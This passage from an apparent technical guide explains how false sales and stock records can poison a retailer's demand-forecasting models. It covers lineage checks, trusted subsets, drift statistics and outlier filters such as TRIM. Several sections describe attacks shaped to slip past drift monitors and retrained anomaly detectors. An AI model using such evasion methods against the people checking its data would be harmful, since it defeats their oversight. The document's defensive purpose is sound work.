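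Payments provide a separate check. Each recorded sale should belong to a receipt, and each receipt should match a card payment, cash or an invoice. Comparing only a supermarket's total takings would miss the false coffee sales, because at $5 a bag they come to $300 over a month, which is easy to overlook. Matching each receipt to its payment confirms only the receipt's total, so it would still miss a row that lists coffee when the customer bought tea at the same price. Gift cards, refunds, card payments that settle the next day and business customers with 30 days to pay all cause mismatches when nothing is wrong.

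The table shows what the checks would find in five cases, assuming the ERP system calculates stock from the same sales and delivery records.

| What someone did | Stock count | Payments | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered 60 false sales in the ERP system | 60 above the record | None for 60 bags | Receipts may be missing |
| Added 60 false sales to the forecasting copy only | Matches | Match the ERP system | The copy differs from the ERP system |
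| Deleted 60 real sales from the ERP system | 60 below the record | Money for 60 bags with no sale | Customers' receipts |
| Booked a delivery of 300 as 360 | 60 below the record | Supplier's invoice is for 300 | Delivery note shows 300 |
| Bought 60 bags and returned them | Matches | Payments and refunds match | Returns log shows 60 returns |

An intruder in the ERP system could make its tables agree with one another, so training records should be compared with evidence from outside the system, such as bank statements and carriers' proofs of delivery. The people who count the stock shouldn't manage the branch or see the recorded figure beforehand.

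A retailer with 20,000 items can't count them all before every retraining. If an attacker has falsified the records of 5% of the items, a random count of 60 items has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the attacker has falsified only one item's records, the chance is 0.3%. Random counts can detect widespread tampering, but to find targeted poisoning, the retailer should also count the items whose planned orders have risen most.

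### Building a trusted subset

Records that pass these checks can form a trusted subset, which several defences in a later section need. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, review evidence from image classifiers on how clean such a subset has to be. Five defences that rely on verified data performed far worse when less than 1% of those data were poisoned. For one of them, a single poisoned image among 100 pushed performance below the random baseline.

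Someone has to compare each sales record with a payment and a stock count, because looking at the record isn't enough to verify it. In the same evidence, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were still correct, and an inspector has even less to examine in a plausible sales figure than in an image. Some false records may still get through these comparisons. If 1% of the records are false and the checks miss one in ten of those, a checked subset of 300 has roughly a one in four chance of still containing at least one.

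The defences that Han and colleagues review assume that the defender has verified anywhere from 100 examples to a fifth of the training data. *KAIROS* (2025), a method for scoring how useful each record is, mostly used 300 clean examples to judge 10,000 noisy ones. Han and colleagues found that the distribution of clean examples across classes mattered more than their number. For sales records, this suggests that the verified set should cover promotions, holidays, slow sellers and every type of branch, with records chosen at random within each group. Han and colleagues also found that even a handful of confirmed poisoned examples helped their detector substantially, so a company should keep the false records it finds instead of deleting them.

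Weeks when an item sold out need a separate mark in the subset, because payments and counts confirm sales but not unmet demand.

### Dropping sources that make the model worse

Lineage can also help find false records that have valid hashes. In 2017, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed judging records in groups that share a source. Their reasoning was that an attacker can usually corrupt only some of the sources, such as a few sensors or customer accounts. The method has four steps:

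1. Divide the untrusted records into groups by source.
2. Train one model on all the records and another without one of the groups.
3. Compare the two on a trusted subset. If the model without the group does better, drop the group permanently.
4. Repeat for every other group.

An older method, Reject on Negative Impact, judges each record separately. One record often changes a model too little to notice, and checking them all requires at least one training run per record. Testing records in groups makes false records easier to notice because their combined effect is larger, and the number of runs depends only on the number of groups.

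#### Tests with trusted data

Baracaldo and colleagues tested the method on a support vector machine, a type of classifier. Each simulated device sent either only honest records or only false ones. In one test, two compromised devices out of twelve sent 200 false records, which lowered accuracy by 20% on average without a defence. The method needed at least 120 trusted records to do better than no defence, and with 280 it was close to perfect.

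They also varied the share of compromised devices. The table shows the classifier's accuracy when each device sent 50 records. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Devices compromised | No defence | Groups dropped by source | Honest records only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

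With 10% of devices compromised, using the defence was worse than using none, perhaps because it also dropped honest devices. Accuracy was higher at 50% than at 30%, which suggests that the results are noisy and small differences mean little.

In another test, on handwritten digits, the method worked nearly perfectly, but it had 150 trusted records and only 120 training records. In practice, a company's trusted subset would be tiny compared with its sales history. If it had more verified records than unverified ones, it could train on the verified ones alone.

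The 2018 follow-up by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, added a calibration step that measures how much accuracy normally changes when an honest group is left out. The method then drops a group only if leaving it out improves accuracy by more than the average change plus one standard deviation. With 300 trusted records, this version still helped when 70% of devices were compromised. But if the changes follow a normal distribution, about 16% of honest groups would exceed that threshold. A retailer with 400 branches could lose the data from about 60 honest ones, so it would need a stricter threshold.

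#### Tests without trusted data

If there is no trusted subset, the method splits each group's records between training and evaluation. When it judges a group, it also removes that group's records from the evaluation data, because a compromised source's evaluation records could otherwise make its training records look useful. In a toy simulation from 2017, removing the false records from training alone lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, which made them seem useful. Removing them from the evaluation data as well raised measured accuracy from 82% to 93%, which showed that they were harmful.

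The 2018 paper tested this version on handwritten digits. The defence helped when less than 25% of the data was poisoned, but at 25% it did no better than having no defence. A later passage contradicts this result, saying that the defence still helps at 25%.

Two compromised sources can also hide each other's false records. In a second simulation, removing the false records from device A lowered measured accuracy from 89% to 78%, because device B had sent records that only the poisoned model classified "correctly". Baracaldo and colleagues suggest rechecking the other sources whenever the method detects a compromised one. In the worst case, the number of training runs then grows with the square of the number of sources, up to 160,000 for 400 branches.

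#### Using the method on sales records

None of these tests involved forecasting. The method would probably miss targeted poisoning if the company compared only overall accuracy. Comparing errors for each product group, and the orders each model would place, should work better.

The choice of groups also matters, because removing a whole branch removes the only history of what its customers buy. Grouping manual corrections by the account that entered them would keep most of that history and match how an insider is likely to work. Legitimate records can also make forecasts worse. For example, a seaside branch with unusual sales might reduce a shared model's accuracy elsewhere. If accuracy improves when a group is removed, the group should be investigated before anyone is accused.

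### Newer ways to judge sources

Research from 2025 and 2026 has continued to score data by source, though none of these studies used sales or purchasing records. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) adapts a model using datasets from several sources, any of which may be corrupt. Its method keeps behaviour that many sources support and suppresses behaviour that only a few support. This requires knowing which source supplied each example, and more sources must support the wanted behaviour than any single unwanted behaviour. A retailer could compare hundreds of branches this way to learn how sales rise before a holiday, but couldn't do so for an item that only one branch sells.

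Other methods use the Shapley value, which measures how much a source improves a model on average when added to different combinations of the other sources. In *Efficient Decentralized Multi-task Dataset Valuation via Model Merging* (2026), a data seller's score fell steadily and eventually became negative as the researchers flipped more of its labels. The flips were random, so this is weak evidence about deliberate poisoning.

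Such scores also depend on the validation data used to judge the sources. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) found that apparently harmless changes to this data can alter the scores. A company could repeat the scoring on several random parts of its trusted subset and act only when a source scores poorly on most of them. Contributors can also inflate their own scores by misreporting their data, as *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) describes. The paper proposes a scoring rule that discourages this, but its analysis assumes that the contributor isn't also poisoning the model.

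Some researchers instead work backward from a bad output to find the contributor responsible. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) explains that when several parties train a model together, this typically requires information about gradients, the adjustments made to the model during training. A company that wants to investigate this way has to save that information before anything goes wrong.

### Genuine records that mislead

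The main limit of lineage is that a record can have a perfect history and still be misleading. Baracaldo and colleagues give the example of a regulator that installs sensors around factories to train a model of which emissions make the air worse. A factory could release a harmful chemical near the sensors on days when the air is expected to be clean, so that the model doesn't connect the chemical with pollution. The sensors would still work correctly, and their signatures would be valid.

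In a shop, the equivalent is a competitor who buys 60 bags of coffee and returns them two weeks later. The receipts, payments and stock counts all match. Even if the training table subtracts returns from the week of the original sale, a model retrained before the coffee comes back still learns from all 60 sales. A business customer's exaggerated announcement also really does come from that customer.

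A false entry by an authorised user passes the same checks on origin. When a store manager types in a false stock count, the log correctly shows that the manager entered it, and the signature is valid. Knowing that entries can be traced may deter some people, and the company can use the log to find everything else that person entered. Staff need their own logins for this, because an entry from a shared account at the stockroom terminal can be traced only to whoever was on shift. Requiring a second person to check large corrections against the shelf would stop a manager acting alone, unless the manager split the correction into small entries. It would not stop a manager who has a colleague willing to sign.

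## Setting a baseline and watching for drift

A company may be able to detect misleading records from a genuine source by watching for drift, which is any change over time in the data or in a model's errors, whatever the cause. It compares new data and forecast errors with a drift baseline, a reference period that represents normal conditions, and investigates large differences.

Most drift has ordinary causes, such as a new housing estate, a price rise or a mild winter that changes what a branch sells. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested poisoning on models that monitor networks of connected devices, and few of its drift alarms coincided with the poisoning. An alarm is therefore a reason to check the records, but only weak evidence of an attack.

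### Sales, forecast errors and orders

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift. Virtual drift is a change in a model's inputs, such as prices, and a monitor can detect it without knowing the outcomes. Real drift is a change in how outcomes depend on inputs, such as customers responding less to discounts, and detecting it typically requires the outcomes. In demand forecasting, the company has these a week later, when it knows what it sold.

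But someone who falsifies sales also falsifies the outcomes used to judge the forecasts. Suppose a branch sells 240 bags of coffee a week, and its forecast is the average of the last eight weeks. Someone starts adding 60 false sales every week. In the first week, the forecast appears 60 bags too low. Each week the average includes one more false figure, and the apparent error shrinks by 7.5 bags. From the ninth week the forecasts look as accurate as before, although they are 60 bags above real sales. The error reappears only when the false sales stop, and the forecasts then look too high.

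Recorded sales would stay 25% above a clean baseline throughout, so the company should monitor sales as well as errors. It should also record the sign of each error. A forecast that is ten bags too low every week has the same MAE as one that alternates between ten too low and ten too high, but only the consistent error suggests a shift.

Monitoring orders can reveal changes that don't affect the sales history, such as a false lead time. But orders vary more than sales (see the second section), so the same change is harder to see in them.

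Monitoring both individual items and supplier totals can catch attacks that monitoring only one would miss. Suppose a supplier provides 200 items with equal sales, each with a weekly standard deviation of 20%. Adding 25% to one item's sales raises the supplier's total by about 0.1%, which is too little to notice. Adding 2% to every item's sales is too small to notice in any single item, but if the items vary independently, it raises the total by 1.4 times the total's standard deviation. Real items don't vary independently, because weather and holidays affect many at once, so it helps to compare the supplier's total with the total for similar goods from other suppliers.

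### Three drift statistics

#### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) divides the baseline values into ranges, often ten with equal shares, and compares how many new values fall in each:

PSI = sum over all ranges of (new share − baseline share) × ln(new share / baseline share)

The population stability index (PSI) is zero when the shares are identical. Banks use it to monitor credit scores, and a common rule of thumb is that a PSI below 0.1 indicates stability and one above 0.25 indicates a large change.

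The rule of thumb would miss the attack on the coffee depot that overwrites a random 4% of weeks with 1,500 bags. The top range's share rises from 10% to 13.6% and each of the other ranges' shares falls to 9.6%, which gives a PSI of only 0.013. Yet the order rises from 1,329 bags to 1,462.

The same thresholds would also cause constant false alarms for a single item. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly:

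(number of ranges − 1) × (1/number of new values + 1/number of baseline values)

With ten ranges and a year of weekly sales on each side, this is about 0.35. The index is more useful for thousands of values, such as all the stock corrections at a group of branches. It also doesn't reflect changes within a range, such as an increase from 1,500 bags to 15,000 when both are in the top range.

#### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

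The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test doesn't require ranges. For every quantity x, it takes the share of new values at or below x and the share of baseline values at or below x. The test statistic D is the largest gap between the two:

D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_baseline(x)|

With n new values and m baseline values, D exceeds about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m) in only 5% of cases when nothing has changed. With two years of weekly sales in both the baseline and the new data, that threshold is 0.19. Falsifying 4% of the depot's weeks can create a gap of at most 0.04. Detecting a gap of that size would take about 2,300 weeks of data in each set, or 44 years.

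The KS test is most sensitive to changes that affect many values, whereas a high order quantile depends on only a few. The KS test and the PSI also ignore the sequence of the weeks. If a company tests each column separately, it misses changes in how columns relate to each other. Someone could swap the sales figures of promotion weeks and ordinary weeks without changing the distribution of either the sales column or the promotion column, and the model would learn that promotions reduce sales.

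A company can also apply the test to forecast errors, as Govindarajulu, Amballa and colleagues did in *Targeted Attacks on Timeseries Forecasting* (2023). They trained neural networks to forecast a household's electricity use and Google's share price, then used full access to the models to alter the recent data fed into them. For electricity, an attack that simply made the forecasts worse gave a D of 1.0, meaning that the errors with and without the attack did not overlap. With one of the stronger methods, D was 0.70 for raising the whole forecast, 0.15 for raising it over a 50-hour period, and 0.036 for limiting its height during that period.

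Govindarajulu and colleagues conclude that targeted attacks are harder to detect. This is clearest for the attacks on a short period. A test on a few dozen errors would detect even a D of 0.70. But a change that affects a fifth of the errors can't raise D above 0.2, however large the change is. A retailer could avoid this dilution by testing the weeks before a holiday separately, pooling data from many branches to get enough errors to test.

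Tests on short stretches of the altered inputs found nothing, but tests on longer stretches found a significant difference. The alterations also contained rapid fluctuations that a simple frequency check could reveal.

#### The cumulative sum chart

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations that would be unremarkable in any single week. It first expresses each new value as z, the number of standard deviations above the baseline mean. It then updates two sums, one for increases and one for decreases:

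upper sum = max(0, previous upper sum + z − k)

lower sum = max(0, previous lower sum − z − k)

The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds h. Subtracting k each week stops ordinary variation from accumulating, and k is usually half the shift the company wants to detect quickly.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. After seven values, the mean rises to about 56.5. No later value is more than three standard deviations from 50, so a chart with three-standard-deviation limits raises no alarm. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 raises one on the fifth value after the change.

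An investigator might assume the problem started when the sum was last zero. In this example, that was after the first value, so the investigator would also check six values from before the change.

For the branch with 60 false coffee sales a week, suppose genuine weekly sales have a standard deviation of 48 bags. Ignoring chance variation, a CUSUM of sales against the clean mean would raise an alarm in the seventh week. A CUSUM of the forecast errors would peak at about 2 and never reach the alarm threshold of 5, because the forecast adapts to the false sales too soon.

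A CUSUM is less useful for detecting isolated false records. At the depot, a week of 1,500 bags adds 2 to the upper sum, and normal weeks then reduce the sum. Two such weeks several months apart would probably not trigger an alarm.

All three statistics also miss edits to old records if the company calculates them only once, when each week's data arrives. An edit to last year's sales records affects the next retraining but not this week's chart. The company should therefore recalculate the charts from the full training table before it retrains.

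### Frozen and rolling baselines

A frozen baseline is a fixed period, such as a year of verified sales. A rolling baseline, such as the previous four weeks, moves forward as new data arrives.

Suppose recorded demand falls by 2% a week for ten weeks. It ends 18% below a frozen baseline but only about 5% below a rolling baseline, the mean of the previous four weeks. If the fall continued for a year, recorded demand would be down 65% but still about 5% below the rolling baseline. At the depot, 5% is a quarter of a standard deviation, which is less than a k of 0.5, so a CUSUM that used the rolling baseline would not accumulate the decline.

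Even with a frozen baseline, detecting the decline would take time. Without chance variation, the depot's CUSUM would pass 5 in the 16th week, when recorded demand was down 28%.

Frozen baselines go out of date. If the depot's genuine demand grew by 10% (half a standard deviation), the chart would raise an alarm after 38 weeks on average and keep raising alarms until someone updated the baseline. The baseline also has to be free of false sales. Otherwise, the chart may raise an alarm when the false sales stop and only genuine sales remain.

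A company can use a rolling baseline to find sudden changes and a frozen one to find slow ones. Updating the frozen baseline should require a reason and approval, because an attacker who can get false sales accepted as the new normal no longer has to hide them. Keeping the old baselines lets the company see whether a series of individually reasonable updates has added up to a large change.

#### What each baseline can't detect

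Many drift detectors compare a recent window of data with a reference window. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) worked out which changes these detectors miss even with unlimited data. The result depends on the choice of windows and holds for any way of measuring the difference between them.

| Reference window | Changes the detector can't see |
|---|---|
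| The window just before the recent one | A pattern that repeats once per window |
| A fixed early period | A later pattern that repeats once per window and has the same average distribution as the early period |
| Everything recorded so far | Changes within the initial period, if the data afterwards stay constant at that period's average |

For example, someone could move sales from the third week to the first week of every four. Each four-week window would contain the same mixture of figures, but a model that learned the pattern would order too much in some weeks and too little in others. A detector that uses only weekly totals can't detect sales moved from Monday to Saturday.

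Hinder and colleagues tested their predictions on artificial streams of 1,000 records. A detector missed a repeating pattern when its recent and reference windows both held 100 records, but found it when the reference window held 150. Combining detectors with different windows therefore helps, because an attacker has to find a change that all of them miss. Methods that look for a change within a single window don't have this particular weakness.

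The same blind spots can be useful. When Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, one-day windows flagged weekends, because people use water differently then. One-week windows mostly ignored the weekly cycle and found the leak, but windows of six and a half days did not work as well. A retailer would probably want windows of whole weeks too, though these could hide false sales that repeat every week.

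### The cost of false alarms

According to a standard table from the statistical software company SAS, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 raises a false alarm once every 465.44 periods on average, or about once every nine years for one item checked weekly. A retailer with 50,000 items would get about 107 false alarms a week, and one with 20,000 would get about 43.

The table below compares this chart with three others. The detection times are the average number of weeks before an alarm when the mean shifts by the given number of standard deviations.

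| Chart | False alarms a week with 50,000 items | Shift of 0.25 | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 107 | 139 | 38 | 10 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 6 | 39 | 249 | 51 | 12 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 10 | 48 | 125 | 37 | 14 |
| Alarm on any value three standard deviations from the mean | 135 | 281 | 155 | 44 |

The third chart would suit a company that is mainly concerned about small, lasting changes. Compared with the first, it gives less than half as many false alarms and detects small shifts slightly sooner, but takes about four weeks longer to detect a large one. The last chart is slow to detect small shifts but quick to detect very large ones, so companies often run it alongside a CUSUM.

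At the depot, a shift of 0.25 means 50 extra bags a week. Each of the four charts would take more than two years on average to detect it, and by then the false sales could fill the whole training history.

Real false-alarm rates are likely to be higher. The calculation assumes that the company knows the true mean and standard deviation, but SigmaXL, another maker of statistical software, says this is unlikely in practice. A mean estimated from 16 weeks is typically wrong by a quarter of a standard deviation. An error of that size has the same effect as a real shift, so the first chart would raise a false alarm every 139 weeks instead of every 465. The calculation also assumes that each week is independent of the last, but high sales in one week often continue into the next.

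Suppose an attacker raises the recorded sales of 50 of the 50,000 items by one standard deviation. For the first ten weeks or so, the first chart would raise alarms for about five of those items each week, along with 107 false alarms. A team that could investigate 20 alarms a week, chosen at random, would probably look at one of the poisoned items. Ranking the alarms by the value of the affected orders would use the team's time better.

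Grouping alarms by supplier could help even more. A supplier with 1% of the items should account for about one false alarm a week, so ten in one week would need an explanation. Grouping them by branch, or by the account that entered the corrections, works the same way.

#### Ordinary errors in stock records

In *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (2008), Nicole DeHoratius and Ananth Raman examined nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% of the records were inaccurate. At that rate, a rule that flagged every mismatch between record and shelf would flag 32,500 of 50,000 items.

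The company needs a baseline for errors in its stock records. It could track how large they usually are at each branch, how often they overstate or understate the stock, and how many corrections each employee enters. Careless mistakes should go in both directions, whereas someone who wants larger orders would keep lowering the recorded stock.

If honest corrections raise and lower recorded stock equally often, about 1 in 1,000 employees who make ten corrections each will lower it every time by chance. Theft also makes downward corrections more common than upward ones, so each branch needs its own baseline ratio. But theft wouldn't explain why one employee's corrections mostly affect a single supplier's goods.

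### A gradual attack on a supermarket's stock order

The most directly relevant test of a monitor comes from a simulation in *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (Naveiro, 2021). A supermarket has 70 days of sales data for one product and must decide how much to stock for the following weekend, Friday to Sunday. Its model learns a trend and a weekly pattern and updates them every day. The supermarket chooses the quantity with the highest expected profit, given the purchase price, the selling price and the lower price it gets for leftovers. With the true sales data, the best quantity is 136 units.

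An attacker who can falsify the last three weeks of sales wants to reduce the order to 116 units or fewer. Naveiro calls this 20% less, but 116 is 20 units, or 14.7%, below 136. Because the model updates every day, it uses the false sales both as recent input and as training data.

#### How the monitor works

The monitor compares the supermarket's model with an alternative model. Each day it divides the probability the supermarket's model gave to that day's sales by the probability the alternative gave. This ratio, H, is a Bayes factor. An H below 1 means that the alternative predicted that day's sales better.

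To find problems that build up over several days, the monitor multiplies recent ratios together:

V today = H today × min(1, V yesterday)

If H is 0.7 for seven days in a row, V falls to 0.08, even though no single day looks strange. The monitor raises an alarm when V drops below a chosen threshold. Capping yesterday's V at 1 stops a run of good days from cancelling out later surprises. V works much like a CUSUM, because taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum.

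#### What the monitor caught and missed

Naveiro compared two ways of choosing the false sales. Both reduced the order to 116 units.

In one attack, a search program looked for the smallest total change to the sales figures. V fell sharply, so the monitor would have raised an alarm. In the other, the program looked for changes that kept V as high as possible. It lowered the figures gradually over the three weekends, and the model adapted to each decline before the next. V stayed close to its level on the true data, so the monitor would have missed the attack.

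A defender who limits only the size of changes is checking the wrong thing, because an attacker who knows how the monitor works may prefer larger changes that follow a believable trend.

Naveiro's other example pushed a forecast upward. A company had to decide whether to pay for an advertisement on a web page, based on the number of visitors forecast for 50 time steps later. An insider added a few fake visits at each of the last 20 or so steps. This raised the forecast from about 80 visitors to more than 105, enough to make the advertisement look worthwhile. A small false trend can evidently have a large effect if a model extends it far into the future. V again showed nothing unusual.

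#### How far the result applies

The supermarket test covered one product, one model and one monitor. Naveiro doesn't give the monitor's threshold and judges the attacks by comparing graphs of V. The test also doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed with different prices or more variable sales.

The attacker knew the supermarket's model, its profit calculation, its monitor and all the true sales up to the day of the decision. Three weeks before that day, a real insider could not have known the sales still to come. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) studied an attacker who alters each record as it arrives, without knowing what comes next. They prove that the attacker's disadvantage from not knowing the data's true distribution shrinks as the attacker's estimate of it improves, and they report nearly optimal attacks in their experiments. But they assume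 the distribution never changes, and the distribution of seasonal sales does change.

Naveiro's monitor compared each day's sales with the forecast of a model that had already learned from the earlier false sales, so in effect it used a rolling baseline. A frozen baseline might have exposed the decline by comparing the third altered weekend with weekends before the attack, but Naveiro didn't test this. Comparing recorded sales with stock counts and payments could also have exposed the decline, unless the attacker had altered those records too.

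### Detectors that learn from what they accept

Some detectors use neural networks instead of fixed formulas, and companies retrain them to keep up with genuine changes. Retraining also lets an attacker poison the detector by gradually teaching it that false data is normal.

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested this on autoencoders used to detect anomalies in industrial equipment. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a set of sensor readings and then tries to reconstruct them. A large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly, because the network has only learned to reconstruct normal readings. The operator regularly retrained the detector on new readings that had not caused an alarm.

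The attacker controlled one sensor and knew everything about the detector. The attacker wanted to send a seriously false reading, such as a low water level that would make a full tank overflow, without setting off an alarm. The attacker first sent slightly false readings, waited for the detector to learn them, and then sent slightly worse ones.

On artificial signals, the attack worked only for moderate changes. To hide the largest change, the attacker needed more false samples than the original training set had samples. The number of false samples needed also rose roughly in proportion to the size of that set, so training a detector on a longer history makes it harder to poison.

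Kravchik and Shabtai then used data from a small water treatment plant built for research, including ten attacks that falsified sensor readings. Poisoning hid none of these attacks at full strength, but it hid four at reduced strength. One of those four was too small to cause an alarm even without poisoning, and halving the alarm threshold exposed it. Adding two related sensors to the detector stopped the other three.

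These results are more encouraging than Naveiro's, but they may apply less to shops. Water flowing into a tank must raise its level, so a false level reading soon conflicts with other sensors. Sales figures are less closely linked, since people who buy more coffee usually buy more filters, but not always. A shop's closest equivalent to adding a sensor is monitoring sales together with payments, deliveries and customer numbers, preferably from systems that no one person can edit all of. The attacker in the water plant also needed large changes, whereas a supplier might be content with a 15% increase. The neural detectors described in the third section did hardly better than guessing against GridTroj, whose changes looked plausible.

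#### Attacks designed around the detector

Most drift detectors were not designed to deal with an attacker. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that most treat drift as unrelated to the model in use, although an attacker chooses changes based on how that model works. According to *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020), existing detectors compare two distributions without examining the new records themselves. The paper also warns that an attacker can add false records during a genuine change.

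*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies systems that detect malicious software. A drift detector selects the programs that differ most from the training data. Analysts inspect and label these programs, and the company adds them to the next training set. To poison the model, an attacker uploads harmless programs altered to contain a trigger. The analysts correctly label them harmless, but the next model may learn to classify any program with that trigger as harmless.

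To succeed, the attacker has to fool both the malware classifier and the drift detector. Yang and colleagues found that some attacks that worked on the classifier worked poorly on the detector, so using two different models gives some protection. In their experiments, they assumed that every program added for retraining came from the attacker, which is more control than an attacker would normally have.

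The same route into the training data could exist in purchasing. A company that gives extra weight to unusual recent sales so that its model adapts faster also gives that weight to unusual false sales. If a drift alarm automatically starts retraining, anyone who can trigger the alarm can choose when the model learns from their records. It would be safer for the alarm to delay retraining until someone has checked the cause.

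### Promotions, seasons and real changes in demand

*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) proposes classifying drift by what changed in the process that produces the data, whereas most existing methods classify it by statistical differences. This is useful in an investigation because a genuine cause usually leaves traces in other records. The table shows what to expect when recorded sales of one item rise at one branch.

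| Cause | Same item at other branches | Payments and stock counts | Same weeks last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion at that branch | No similar rise | Match | Usually no similar rise |
| Season or holiday | Similar rise | Match | Similar rise |
| A rival shop nearby has closed | No similar rise, but this branch sells more of other goods too | Match | No similar rise |
| False sales in the ERP system | No similar rise | Don't match | No similar rise |
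| Someone buys goods and later returns them | No similar rise | Match | No similar rise |

The company should first allow for the changes it expects. If earlier half-price weeks tripled an item's sales and the current one multiplied them by six, only the remaining doubling needs an explanation. If coffee sales rise by 25% at one branch and 5% elsewhere, a rise of about 19% is specific to that branch. This comparison fails if someone has also falsified the other branches' data, so it is useful to compare the supplier's sales with its competitors' as well.

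Seasons are harder to allow for because a two-year history contains only two Decembers. Averaging the seasonal pattern over a whole product group gives a steadier estimate than one item's history does, though it can hide an item whose seasonal pattern differs from the group's. Sales around holidays that change date each year, such as Easter, should be matched across years by holiday rather than by calendar week.

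Extra sales that begin shortly before each retraining and stop soon afterwards are another possible sign of poisoning. However, the company may retrain at the end of the month, when some business customers place their largest orders. Checking whether the extra sales came from the tills or from manual entries would help to distinguish poisoning from genuine orders.

Promotions make false sales records harder to detect. If earlier promotions multiplied sales by two to four, an attacker can make a promotion that doubled sales look as if it quadrupled them, and the recorded sales will still be within the normal range. A wider alarm threshold during promotions would prevent false alarms but make the false records even harder to detect. The company could instead keep the normal threshold for the difference between recorded sales and payments, because a promotion changes both by the same number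 of units.

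## Filtering the data and training for tolerance of corruption

Tracing and monitoring will miss some false records. A company can also have software discard records that look wrong, or keep them and use a training method or ordering rule that limits their effect. Researchers have tested these defences on spam filters, house prices, traffic counts and simulated demand, but apparently not on a company's real ordering records.

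### Removing outliers

The simplest filter removes outliers, the records that differ most from the rest. This catches typing errors and careless attacks. However, common filters rely on the assumption that false records lie far from genuine ones, and *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) explains that stronger attacks can easily break it. At the invented coffee depot, a filter that removes every week more than three standard deviations from the mean would keep false weeks of 1,500 bags but delete a genuine week of 1,650.

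Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked five filters for data with two classes, such as spam and normal email. Each filter learned what was normal from the whole table, including the false records, and then discarded the most unusual ones. They measured:

- the distance from the average record of the same class;
- the same distance, but only along the line between the two class averages;
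- how badly a model trained on all the data fits the record;
- how far the record departs from the few patterns that explain most of the data;
- the distance to the record's fifth-nearest neighbour.

None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past these filters, but their new ones did. With 3% poisoned data, the new attacks raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

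The nearest-neighbour filter fails when false records are close to one another. At the depot, a single false week of 3,000 bags has no close neighbours, so the filter removes it. If there are six such weeks, each has five neighbours at a distance of zero, and all six look more normal than any genuine week. The filter may then remove a genuine peak that has no close neighbours.

A small cluster hardly moves a class average, so filters based on averages resist this trick. To get past those filters, Koh and colleagues searched for the most damaging records that stayed within the filters' limits. The filter based on a model's fit can miss false records because its model has already trained on them and may fit them well.

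These attackers knew the clean data, the test data and the defender's training method, which an outsider rarely would. The models were also linear classifiers, not forecasters. But false records also got past an outlier detector in the electricity tests described in the third section. It therefore seems safer to use a filter to flag records for checking against payments and stock counts than to let it delete them.

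### TRIM

Jagielski and colleagues designed TRIM for linear regression. It looks for records that don't fit the relationship between the inputs and the outcome, even if each value is ordinary by itself. Someone first has to tell it how many records are false. It then works as follows:

1. Leave out that number of records at random and fit the model to the rest.
2. Use the model to calculate the error for every record, including those left out.
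3. Drop the specified number of records with the largest errors and refit the model to the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error on the kept records stops changing.

Suppose a shop sells 100 bags of coffee in a normal week and 10 more for every 10 cents of discount. Someone has changed the recorded sales for the week with a 60-cent discount from 160 bags to 100. TRIM is run with the number of false records set to one, and it happens to start by leaving out the week with a 30-cent discount.

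| Discount | Recorded sales | Error after first fit | Error after second fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 110 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 cents | 120 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 cents | 130 | 7 | 0 |
| 40 cents | 140 | 15 | 0 |
| 50 cents | 150 | 24 | 0 |
| 60 cents | 100 (false) | 28 | 60 |

In the first fit, each 10 cents of discount adds only 1.6 bags. The false week has the largest error, so TRIM drops it and brings back the 30-cent week. The second fit gives the true effect of 10 bags. The false week still has the largest error, so TRIM stops.

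#### Results and guarantee

TRIM's mean squared error was usually within 1% of the unpoisoned model's under the attacks from the third section, with 4% to 20% of the records false. Jagielski and colleagues report that TRIM improved on RANSAC, which fits many random subsets of the data, by a factor of 75, and on Reject on Negative Impact, the method from the fifth section that judges records one at a time, by a factor of 71.

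The reported improvement over Huber's method, which gives large errors less weight, was a factor of 1,295. The largest damage the attacks did to an undefended model was a factor of 155.7, so Huber's method seems to have been worse than no defence in that case. Statisticians designed it for accidental errors, but these attackers chose false records that resembled genuine ones.

TRIM also has a mathematical guarantee. Let a be the number of false records divided by the number of genuine ones. For ordinary least squares, the best possible solution to TRIM's problem has a mean squared error, on at least a share 1 − a of the genuine records, of no more than

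1 / (1 − a) × the clean model's mean squared error

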